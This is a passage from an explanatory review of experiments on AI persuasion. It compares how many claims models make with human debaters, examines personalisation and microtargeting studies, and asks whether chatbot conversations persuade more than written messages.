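The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second study alone, while the other figures in that column pool the studies. In the first study alone, the AI led the elite debaters by 6.0 pp, so coaching may have closed about a third of the gap. But the debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance.

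Across the first two studies, the researchers estimated each human's persuasiveness separately. The 318 estimates count the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 pp, below the AI's average of 13.9 pp. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The chat rules probably put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text, which kept them from using AI themselves, or type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with ready-made answers would be faster, but not by enough to match the AI. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

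### Slowing the model down

The second study tested whether this difference explained the AI's lead. Some participants talked to a model that had to write and respond at roughly the pace of the elite debaters. The delay was easy to impose, but models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer, so the researchers reset the target every day to correct for the errors so far. As a hypothetical example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the planned conversations, the next day's target would be 45 words, since averaging 45 over the remaining 60% would bring the overall average to 51 (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51).

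With the cap, the model averaged 55 words per reply and took 92 seconds to send each one. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and it was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the ordinary model in the same study. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Conversations with the capped model had as many turns as those with the ordinary one, so fewer turns don't explain the loss.

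This is the strongest evidence in either set of experiments that volume matters, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the capped or the ordinary model. Both ran on the same systems, used the same information prompt, and argued for the same positions.

But the number of claims alone doesn't easily explain the tie with the debaters. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five. The capped model made about 12 and persuaded no better. Either a good debater's claims are more persuasive than a model's, or debaters persuade in some other way as well.

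### What is a claim worth?

The capped model made 25 fewer claims and was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive, a loss of about 0.17 points per claim. The estimate from the 2025 experiments was 0.30 points per claim. Given the uncertainty in the size of the loss, the capped model's figure could be between 0.11 and 0.22 points, which is still below the 2025 range, so the difference is probably not just noise.

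Diminishing returns could explain it. The 2025 conversations mostly contained fewer than ten claims, and a fourth claim may persuade a listener more than a thirty-first. A speaker forced to be brief may also drop the weakest claims, so the 25 missing claims may have been less persuasive than the 12 that remained.

The 2025 data weakly suggest the same thing. For each round of conversations, the table shows the information prompt's gain in persuasion over the plain prompt, divided by the number of claims it added.

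| Comparison | Claims per conversation | Gain (pp) | Gain per added claim (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, study 1, first conversation | 2.4 to 8.9 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| 2025, study 1, second conversation | 1.6 to 8.0 | 2.65 | 0.41 |
| 2025, study 2 | 3.4 to 9.1 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| 2025, study 3 | 4.3 to 21.8 | 2.81 | 0.16 |
| 2026, capped to ordinary model | 12 to 37 | 4.2 | 0.17 |

The two comparisons that go beyond ten claims show the smallest gains per claim. This calculation is rough because it credits the whole gain to the claims, and different models took part in different rounds. In the third study alone, the same calculation gives 0.36 pp per claim for GPT-4.5 and 0.13 pp for Grok 3, so the model matters at least as much as the number of claims it has already made.

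Hackenburg and colleagues' analysis of the expert comparison assumes diminishing returns. It puts the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds the same amount of persuasion. If the capped and ordinary models lay exactly on such a curve, each doubling would add about 2.6 pp, so a thirteenth claim would add 0.30 pp and a thirty-seventh only 0.10 pp.

The 2025 figure also averages over hundreds of positions and many weaker models, while the later study used ten positions that debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Researchers therefore can't apply the effect per claim from one experiment to another, or multiply 0.30 pp by a hundred claims to predict a 30-point change.

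### Did the claims cause the difference?

In the expert comparison, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with models. This figure overstates how much claims determine whether an individual changes their mind, because averaging removes the differences between individuals.

Suppose that differences in the number of claims cause the differences between groups, and that the groups' true effects vary by about 3 points around their mean. Individual people's changes of opinion vary much more, by perhaps 20 points, because of things like mood, prior knowledge and carelessness with the slider. Claims would then explain only about 2% of the variation between individuals. Averaging a thousand people in each group would shrink the individual variation to about 0.6 points, so claims would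 explain about 96% of the variation between groups, even though the effect of each claim is the same. The high figure means that group averages closely follow the number of claims, not that anyone could predict a person's change of opinion from the number of claims they heard.

The relationship between claims and persuasion across groups could also have another cause, because the human groups made few claims, the models made many, and humans and models differ in plenty of other ways. The researchers tried to address this by estimating, for individual conversations, whether it mattered who was persuading after accounting for the number of claims. Without the capped model, it made no detectable difference. With the capped model included, humans were an estimated 1.4 pp more persuasive than models that made the same number of claims, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. One would expect this,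 since debaters who made fewer than five claims tied with a model that made 12.

Because the cap was randomly assigned, we can conclude that it reduced persuasion, but it changed at least three things at once. Replies were shorter, arrived later, and contained fewer claims, and each of these changes could matter by itself. Long replies leave room to explain why a fact is relevant. Instant replies may give the listener less time to think of objections, a possibility the researchers raise.

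The participants' ratings give some support to the idea that models persuade by supplying more claims. After the cap, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. So the cap hurt the informative side of the conversation most. Participants also rated the capped model 7.5 points more human, which may have weakened any deference to a machine, although the labelling experiments suggest that this effect would be small.

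When the researchers included both word count and claim count in one statistical model, claim count was more strongly linked to persuasion. That result is correlational, but the brevity arm of *Just the Facts* also suggests that claims matter more than length, because the language model mainly dropped friendly talk and still persuaded people. The word cap cut length further, from 294 words to 55, and at that length a language model has to drop evidence too.

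Claim density is probably one of several causes of persuasion. The two rise together across prompts, models and human speakers, and both fall when researchers slow a model down. But nobody has yet varied claim density alone, which would require holding length and speed constant while replacing some of the claims with explanation or conversation.

### Why would the number matter?

Even if more claims do cause more persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't use their data to distinguish between three explanations of why. For example, a woman who opposes a new tram line might be mildly in favour after a model gives her thirty claims about trams.

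Each claim may have shifted her view slightly, as she learned that trams cut traffic, then that they last longer than buses, then that fares in a similar city fell. Or only one claim may have mattered. She was worried about the shops on her street, and the twenty-third claim was about shops that did well after the building work ended. If the model had made only five claims, it probably would have left that one out.

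The remaining possibility is that she read thirty facts too quickly to weigh any of them and concluded that a position with so many facts supporting it must be sound. Psychologists call such a shortcut a heuristic, and the idea that the number of arguments can serve as one goes back at least to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in 1984. They found that people with little stake in an issue agreed more when they read more arguments, even weak ones. People affected by the issue paid attention to quality, and extra weak arguments did not persuade them more. Petty and Cacioppo called careful weighing the central route to persuasion and reliance on cues such as the number of arguments the peripheral route.

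The woman is responding to reasons only if she weighs the claims or finds the one that answers her worry. If she merely counts them, the model could have persuaded her with thirty irrelevant or false claims.

Some of the evidence suggests that the content of the claims matters, not just their number. If only the number mattered, the social norms prompt, with 12 claims, should have beaten the plain prompt, with four, and Grok 3 should have been the most persuasive model with the information prompt. Another possibility is that a model needs many claims to hit on the right one. In that case, telling the 2025 models about the listener's views and reasons should have helped them find that claim sooner, but it added less than half a point. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people often state their worries during the conversation anyway.

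Other findings fit more than one explanation. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 pp near the bottom of the knowledge range and 5.4 pp near the top). People who know little are less able to judge a claim and so more likely to rely on the number of claims. But more of the claims are also new to them, and new information should move them further even if they weigh it carefully. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This would happen if people relied on the number of claims, but also if they weighed each claim carefully and couldn't check whether it was true.

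Attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so how long an effect lasts is another test. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the expert comparison again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp. The AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, the opposite of what one would expect if the AI had relied more on shortcuts. But the humans' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so the difference between the two percentages is weak evidence.

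## Does tailoring the message to the listener help?

If one claim out of thirty answers the listener's real worry, a model told of that worry beforehand could open with that claim. Information about her age, party or personality might also help it choose better claims. People have feared tailored persuasion at least since the 2016 American election, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements. Language models make tailoring much cheaper because they can write a new message for every reader.

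Researchers use the word "personalisation" for two things. Targeting by traits means using facts such as people's age, party or personality to predict what will persuade them. Answering a stated view means responding to the views and reasons a person has given. For example, a 34-year-old nurse who votes Labour might oppose a new runway. A model given only her age, job and party might predict that she worries about the climate, and tell her that newer planes burn less fuel. If she has written that she works nights and sleeps under the flight path, the model can tell her about soundproofing grants.

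Another problem with targeting by traits is that it helps only if different kinds of people respond differently to the same message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that such differences are rare, and that a good political message moves most groups by similar amounts. It also cites a large earlier test by Ben Tappin and others in which targeting helped, but only on some issues.

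### What the British experiments told their models

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving a model personal information:

- **In the prompt (first study):** they added the person's starting rating, and the person's written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- **In training (second study):** they fine-tuned models on earlier conversations. About half of these came with the person's rating and explanation and nine further details, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
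- **In the choice of replies (second and third studies):** they trained the reward model, the judge that picks among drafted replies, on the same mixture. They then randomised whether it saw the person's details when it made its picks.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who had talked to a persuasive model that had their personal data with people who had talked to one that didn't. Pooled across methods and studies, the data added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%. They report that the gain never exceeded 1 point for any method in any study. The information prompt, which any campaign could use without knowing anything about its audience, added about five times as much as personal data.

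The pooled figure mixes personalisation based on a person's stated view with personalisation based on their traits. The prompt method used only the stated view, the other two methods used both, and none used traits alone. The reward-model method also had limited room to benefit from personal data, which could only change which of several drafts the reward model picked. For commercial models, that choice made little difference even without personal data.

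### Two studies that found more

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular psychological profiles. They ran seven small experiments with a total of 1,788 people. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads, such as one written for somebody "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for somebody "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they favoured the extravert's ad. Openness and conscientiousness showed the same pattern, but agreeableness did not. Of the 33 effects tested across all seven experiments, 20 were statistically significant in the expected direction.

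Most of these tests compared an ad that suited the reader with one that suited somebody else. Only the last experiment, with 297 people, used a generic ad as the comparison. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both fitted to the person's most unusual personality trait. People low in conscientiousness, for example, read that they could sleep in and forget about schedules. People whose first ad was the personalised Rome one rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, the differences could have been due to chance.

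A year later, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested tailoring in live, ten-minute written debates. They paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another participant to debate a question such as whether students should wear uniforms, and randomly assigned each person a side. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

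When GPT-4 had the six facts, its odds of winning greater agreement were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without them (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human debater's, a difference that could be due to chance. Human debaters didn't benefit from having the facts.

Odds can make a difference look larger than it is. If, hypothetically, 30% of people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent, the share would be about 34% for plain GPT-4 and 44% for GPT-4 with personal facts, based on the published odds.

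The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effects of the machine and the data. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the data. The version with personal data had about 49% higher odds (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49), with a P value of 0.04, but each version debated only 150 people. The 95% confidence interval implied by that P value runs from roughly 2% to 117% higher odds.

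Later work has sometimes misreported this comparison. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and calls the role of personalisation "decisive". Its own experiment therefore used only personalised persuasive texts, so it can't show whether personalisation helped.

### Two studies that found little

Hackenburg and Margetts ran the largest of the early tests, with 8,587 Americans and messages GPT-4 wrote in July 2023. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some messages were generic. For others, the researchers gave GPT-4 between one and nine of the reader's attributes, such as religion, occupation or party, and told it to use them without mentioning them. Another group read messages tailored to attributes they did not have.

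Generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, correctly targeted ones by 4.83 and wrongly targeted ones by 3.12. Correctly targeted messages did not differ significantly from either generic or wrongly targeted ones. Each extra attribute used for targeting added 0.13 points, which was also not statistically significant.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result on immigration and school teaching, in two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial position. It wrote a generic message for some people, and for others it first received their answers to background questions, ranging from income and marital status to political ideology. The persuasive messages and chats mostly moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 pp, and the tailored messages did no better than the generic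 ones.

In a related test with 4,955 participants, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports no significant gain from having GPT-4 write in the language of a particular American political party.

The table gives each experiment's results on personal data, comparing tailored messages with untailored ones from the same kind of model.

| Experiment | What the model knew | People in the comparison | Gain over the untailored version |
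|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | One personality trait | 297 | 0.43 on a 7-point rating of the Rome ad; no clear gain for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | 300 | About 49% higher odds of greater agreement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine traits | About 6,900 | −1.4 pp, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Background traits and politics | About 1,250 | None detected |
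| Hackenburg and colleagues | Stated view and reasons, sometimes with nine details | Tens of thousands | +0.43 pp |

### Why the studies disagree

Akbulut and colleagues attribute some of the conflict to differences in how studies define and implement personalisation. The choice of comparison group matters at least as much, as Hackenburg and Margetts' results on support for NATO show. Messages that fitted the reader's real attributes moved opinion by 5.62 pp, significantly less than the generic message, which moved it by 8.37 pp. Targeting would have seemed to work extremely well if the only comparison had been with messages for somebody with other attributes, which moved opinion by 0.96 pp.

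A mismatched message can reduce persuasion even if a matched one doesn't increase it, so comparing the two can overstate the benefit of tailoring. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether matching their ads helped or mismatching them hurt. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes the same problem with charity appeals. Appeals with the wrong personal details did worse than the others in both of its studies, but appeals with the right details beat generic ones in only one.

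Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that a correctly targeted message can do worse than a generic one because GPT-4 had a crude idea of what, say, Democrats believe, and wrote to the stereotype. Matz and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave ChatGPT a whole personality profile. It wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for one person, so they went back to using a single trait. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, tailoring seems to have changed GPT-4's wording more than its arguments. The tailored messages were worded differently from the generic ones, but one-sentence summaries of their arguments were almost indistinguishable.

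The studies also measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found an ad, which doesn't show whether it changed their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* uses the same kind of measure. In two rounds, with 440 and 804 participants, people rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the language suited their level of openness to experience. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one ad or speech per topic, people rated the matched versions as more effective, but there was no detectable increase in their willingness to pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments with a similar split, in which changes to a chatbot's style altered trust and empathy without consistently altering donations.

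The 0.43 in the Rome experiment and the 0.43 in the British ones are on different scales, so the match is a coincidence. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the Rome gain would be about 7 points.

### How many people would it take?

Small experiments can't detect a gain as small as the British one. A standard formula gives the number of people that each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² ÷ gain²

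The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The spread is how much individual ratings typically vary, which we can assume is 20 points. For a gain of 0.43 points:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 0.185 ≈ 34,000

An experiment would therefore need about 34,000 people in each arm, or 68,000 in total. Adjusting for people's starting ratings reduces the spread. If the spread fell to 15 points, the experiment would need about 19,000 people in each arm, and each arm would still be more than twice the size of Hackenburg and Margetts' entire sample.

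Suppose an experiment used a 100-point scale with the same spread of 20 and had 150 people per arm, the size of Salvi and colleagues' comparison between the two versions of GPT-4. If the true gain were 0.43 points, the experiment would have roughly a 5% chance of finding a significant difference, hardly more than if there were no gain at all. Any significant difference would have to be at least 4.5 points, about ten times the true gain. If researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results, published small studies will tend to overestimate the gain.

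There is only indirect evidence of selective reporting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. One statistical test suggested that smaller studies gave systematically different results, but another method found no sign of missing studies. Only one of the seven, the GPT-4 debate experiment, involved personalisation. Salvi and colleagues registered their design in advance, which limits how far they could have shaped the analysis to fit the data, and Matz and colleagues reported their failures along with their successes. I would not accuse either team of selective reporting, but a single result at P = 0.04 from 300 people is weak support for a large effect.

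The null results are also limited, because they don't rule out small gains. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 pp or more, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43 pp. For Hackenburg and Margetts, the published P value implies that the effect of targeting could have been anything from a loss of about 3.6 pp to a gain of about 0.8 pp.

Most of these results are compatible, and the studies disagree mainly in their headlines. With a spread of 20 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 4% higher odds, which falls just inside the range for the GPT-4 debates. The British study gives the best single estimate of what personal data adds, because it has by far the largest sample and measures opinion directly.

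### What a chat learns without personal data

The British estimate of 0.43 pp measures the value of having information about the listener before the conversation begins, not the full value of relevance. A model without that information can still respond to what the listener types. Suppose the nurse talks to such a model. It opens with jobs and trade, she answers that she works nights and needs to sleep during the day, and its second message is about soundproofing. A model that had her written explanation from the start would have opened with soundproofing, but by the seventh turn both conversations might contain much the same arguments.

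The British study's design probably made this head start shorter than usual. All participants wrote down their reasons before the chat, whether or not the model would see them, so the reasons were fresh in their minds and ready to repeat.

To measure the value of relevance itself, researchers would have to stop the model from adapting to what it hears. Lin and colleagues' ban on personalisation in Poland, which cost the models little, was one attempt. But a model that answers a question at all is already adapting to some degree, so it is unclear how completely the instruction worked. (Relevance that arises during the exchange is also one reason a conversation might beat a written message.)

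This may help to explain why the GPT-4 debates gave a larger result. Because the researchers had assigned the sides, what people typed wasn't a reliable guide to what they believed. GPT-4 was also told to write only one or two sentences at each stage. With little to learn from the debate and little room to argue, it may have been helped more by six facts about its opponent than it would have been in an open conversation. But the models that wrote static messages for Hackenburg and Margetts and for Argyle and colleagues couldn't learn anything from their readers either, and being given the readers' traits brought no detectable advantage. My guess is that chance contributed a good part of the debate result.

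### Stated reasons and long histories

The evidence that targeting by traits doesn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that answering people's stated reasons doesn't help. In a cleaner test of answering stated reasons, everyone would explain their view, and then half would read a rebuttal of their own reasons while the other half read a rebuttal of the most common ones. Neither group could reply, so neither model could adjust its arguments along the way.

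Research on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or toxic posts, offers related evidence. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) claims in its title only that fitting replies to their context can help, not that it always does. The paper also describes the persuasiveness of tailored counterspeech as comparatively underexplored. Online quarrels are very different from policy questions, so the result is weak evidence of how much tailoring would help change political opinions.

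*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that, in simulated group discussions, giving a model a user's characteristics, such as religious belief, changed opinions more than giving it the user's previous answer. It hypothesizes that broad profiles persuade better than stated opinions alone. But simulated opinions are not evidence about people, and the experiments with real readers found that traits added little to persuasion.

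The model in each of these experiments also received little personal data, either one trait, a short list of answers, or a paragraph that someone wrote for a survey. A chatbot with a memory might have months of someone's questions about their health, money and family, and would not have to guess from a party label. The covert experiment on Reddit came closer to this situation because its model drew on people's posting histories. Hackenburg and Margetts found that nine attributes did no better than one, but this doesn't settle whether more detailed personal data would help, because all nine were just labels.

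Newer models may also be better at using personal data. The experiments from 2024 tested GPT-4 and its predecessors, and the British ones ended in May 2025. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the null result, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had described their finding as a probable lower bound on what models could do with personal data, and had said they expected later experiments to find some advantage. The largest experiment since then found an advantage of less than half a point.

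## Does conversation persuade more than a written message?

A chatbot discussing a new runway can change its argument if someone mentions that she works nights, which a leaflet can't do. Conversation may also help in less obvious ways. It usually takes longer than reading a leaflet, which leaves room for more claims. A model stays courteous with somebody who makes the same complaint five times. And people may be more receptive to a partner that seems to listen, whatever it tells them.

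Replying might also make people think harder, because it is hard to skim a message you have to answer. In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, attitudes last longer when people have worked through the arguments. But Argyle and colleagues point out that this effort can also make people harder to persuade, because those who engage closely with an unwelcome argument also think of reasons to reject it.

### Nine minutes of chat against 200 words

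The largest direct comparison comes from the British experiments. In two of the three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting with a model. GPT-4o wrote the messages in one study and GPT-4.5 in the other. Conversations with the same models moved opinion more than the messages did, by 2.94 percentage points with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5 (52% more).

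Those percentages imply that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41 = 7.2 and 3.60 ÷ 0.52 = 6.9) and the chats by a little over 10. The messages, which take about a minute to read, had roughly two-thirds of the effect of the conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. This comparison can help a campaign choose between a chatbot and a short message. But because the people who chatted also spent far longer on the issue, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from being able to reply.

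### Longer texts and equal arguments

The gap mostly disappears when researchers give the written version more time or the same arguments.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not, as far as they knew, had the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer. The parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year. One group received no message. The others spent at least three minutes either reading their own government's public-health text, of 589 to 680 words, or chatting with one of two GPT-4o chatbots. One chatbot wrote in its usual style, and the other kept to three conversational sentences per message. Both received the parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

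The team measured effects in Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of individual scores. The government text had an effect of 0.53, the ordinary chatbot 0.48 and the conversational chatbot 0.33. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but neither chatbot beat the text. After 45 days, only the text still had a detectable effect (0.17).

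The conversational chatbot had the smallest effect, although the researchers designed it to feel more like talking to a person. It also wrote the least, averaging 373 words against 821 for the ordinary chatbot. Parents typed only 63 words, so neither model had many objections to answer. More parents dropped out partway through the chatbot conditions. The researchers filled in the missing ratings statistically, which works less well if parents left because the chatbot annoyed them.

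Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot beat an official brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot. Other vaccine trials have no written comparison. For example, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* compares two weeks of chatbot access with usual care among parents in China, so it can't show whether a good leaflet would have worked as well.

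Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, held the arguments constant instead of the time. He tried to move people who supported or opposed cutting immigration to the United States towards the middle of a seven-point scale. Some chatted with GPT-4o, some chatted with a person who could earn a $1 bonus for succeeding, and some read a list of arguments. GPT-4o and the human persuaders had the same list. All three methods brought people about 10 percentage points closer to the middle, with no significant differences between them. But each group had fewer than 300 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for conversation.

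Argyle and colleagues also expected conversation to persuade more than a single message. They compared single messages with two kinds of six-turn conversation. In one, GPT-4 argued its case directly, and in the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for changing. They predicted that motivational interviewing would work best, but neither kind of conversation was clearly more persuasive than one generic message.

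Hackenburg and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with this one, but the two may be compatible. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have noticed a 3-point gain. But their messages and chats moved opinion by only about 2.5 to 4 points. A 41% to 52% gain on effects that small would be between 1 and 2 points, which they could easily have missed.

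In the smallest of these studies, *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), Alavi, Wang and colleagues gave 43 people the same five facts about recycling or public transport in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group thought the topic more important than before, compared with 29% of the essay group, but the same share of each group, 29%, felt more inclined to act. Participants judged their own change, and these two groups had 14 people each.

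A conversation can also change the model's position. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people read a model's statements on a controversial topic or debate the topic with a chatbot. The participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbots moved towards the participants' positions. A chatbot that gives ground stops arguing for its original position, whereas a written message stays the same whatever the reader thinks. Models with firm instructions to persuade are probably less prone to this.

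### Debunking with few facts to hand

Written facts did much worse in the days after two American political shootings. The 2026 version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covers people with conspiratorial views about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 (472 people) or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). The researchers randomly gave each person a debunking conversation, a static list of the facts available at the time, or an unrelated chat.

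| Drop in belief after the debunking conversation | Trump attempt | Kirk killing |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the unrelated chat | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Compared with the list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

The list lowered belief by only about 1 point, which is the difference between the two rows. The British messages did far better, probably because they argued for a position. A list of facts doesn't rebut any particular theory, and someone who thinks Trump staged the shooting needs a different rebuttal from someone who blames Democratic operatives. Some of the conversation's advantage here may therefore come from argument, which a written message can also contain.

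The public knew almost nothing about the Trump gunman at that point, so the model had little evidence to offer. The share of its sentences that relied on logic and evidence was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while so much was unknown (by 7.2 points), encouraged people to rely on credible sources (6.2) and asked open questions (5.2). More information was available after Kirk's death, and the model argued much as it did about older theories, but put more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy thinking does.

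The model chose these tactics itself, so the figures don't show which of them worked. But belief fell by about the same amount in both experiments, which suggests that a model can partly make up for missing evidence. The model could still point out that nobody had produced evidence of a plot, which the researchers counted as reasoning from evidence. The version of the model in *Just the Facts* that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument couldn't do this.

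Later surveys gave mixed results. Two months after the Trump conversations, people who had received the debunking had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt on his life. After the Kirk conversations, debunking made no detectable difference to beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

### Questions instead of facts

If dialogue persuades by making people think, a chatbot that only asks questions should do well. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested one based on street epistemology, a way of talking to people about how they came to believe something, without arguing against it. The chatbot asked believers in a conspiracy theory for their reasons, then discussed their reservations, and supplied no facts of its own. Other believers wrote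 about either their reasons or their reservations, without a chatbot.

Belief fell in all of these groups, with no significant differences between them. If anything, it fell most among the people who reflected on their reservations without a chatbot. The researchers chose people who had rated a theory between 6 and 9 out of 10, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean. Every group did some kind of reflecting, so there was no group without it for comparison.

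In this case, a conversation without facts was no better than a writing exercise. Meyer and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment on genetically modified food, in which a chatbot that supplied arguments was no more effective than a list of those arguments.

### Patience and feeling understood

The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues that slowed a model down to human speed helps to separate the effect of patience from that of information. People stayed for an average of 6.4 turns with the slowed model, 6.5 with the ordinary model and 4.7 with the coached debaters. The slowed model kept people talking about as long as the ordinary one but persuaded them less. It was only about as persuasive as the debaters, even with nearly two more turns. Patience therefore doesn't seem to persuade people much by itself.

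After the cap, ratings of feeling understood also fell only about half as much as ratings of argument strength and learning. But people aren't always good judges of what they have learned. In the study by Alavi and colleagues, players of the text game reported learning less than the essay readers but scored higher on a quiz a day later.

Other results suggest that feeling heard contributes less than information does:

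- Walter's participants enjoyed the AI conversation more than the other methods and felt that it addressed their concerns better. Neither rating predicted a change of opinion once he accounted for how much people had learned and how far they trusted the source.
- Parents in the vaccine trial found the ordinary chatbot more empathetic than the government text, but it was no more persuasive.
- In 71% of the human conversations in the expert comparison, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

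In the vaccine study, parents whose chats centred on empathy ended up less willing to vaccinate. That may be because reluctant parents prompted more sympathetic replies from the model.

However, Argyle and colleagues found that motivational interviewing worked about as well as direct argument, so listening isn't useless. The models in these studies were generally courteous, so we can learn little from the results about how much rudeness would reduce persuasion.

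### Why the studies differ

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why the studies in their meta-analysis disagreed. The meta-analysis compares models with human persuaders, so it bears on dialogue only indirectly. A positive result for conversation would mean that models do better relative to people in a chat than in a single message, which doesn't show that chats persuade more than messages.

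Analyzed on its own, the choice between a single message and a conversation made no detectable difference. When the analysis also included the type of model and the subject, models did worse in single messages than in conversations, by 0.49 standard deviations (interval 0.22 to 0.77).

The second figure deserves little weight. The analysis estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. GPT-4 is also the only type of model tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, the analysis has to use the difference between politics and health found in studies of GPT-3. The counts are also inconsistent, with five conversational estimates in the list of studies but four in the analysis of format.

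Setting the direct comparisons side by side is more informative.

| Study | Written version | What was equal | Chat compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 200-word message | Model writing the text | 2.94 and 3.60 pp better |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | Model and similar arguments | No clear difference |
| Walter | List of arguments | Arguments available | No significant difference |
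| Sehgal and colleagues | Government health text | Minimum time | No better, and shorter-lived |
| Alavi and colleagues | Essay | Five facts | More important to people, no more intention to act |
| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* | List of known facts | Event discussed | 5.6 and 6.5 points better |

Conversation is clearly more persuasive than text that is short or makes no argument, but its advantage shrinks or disappears when the text makes similar arguments or people spend a similar amount of time on it. This pattern isn't conclusive, because the studies with better-matched texts were all much smaller than the British experiments, and the studies cover different subjects.

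### How much of the gain is extra information?

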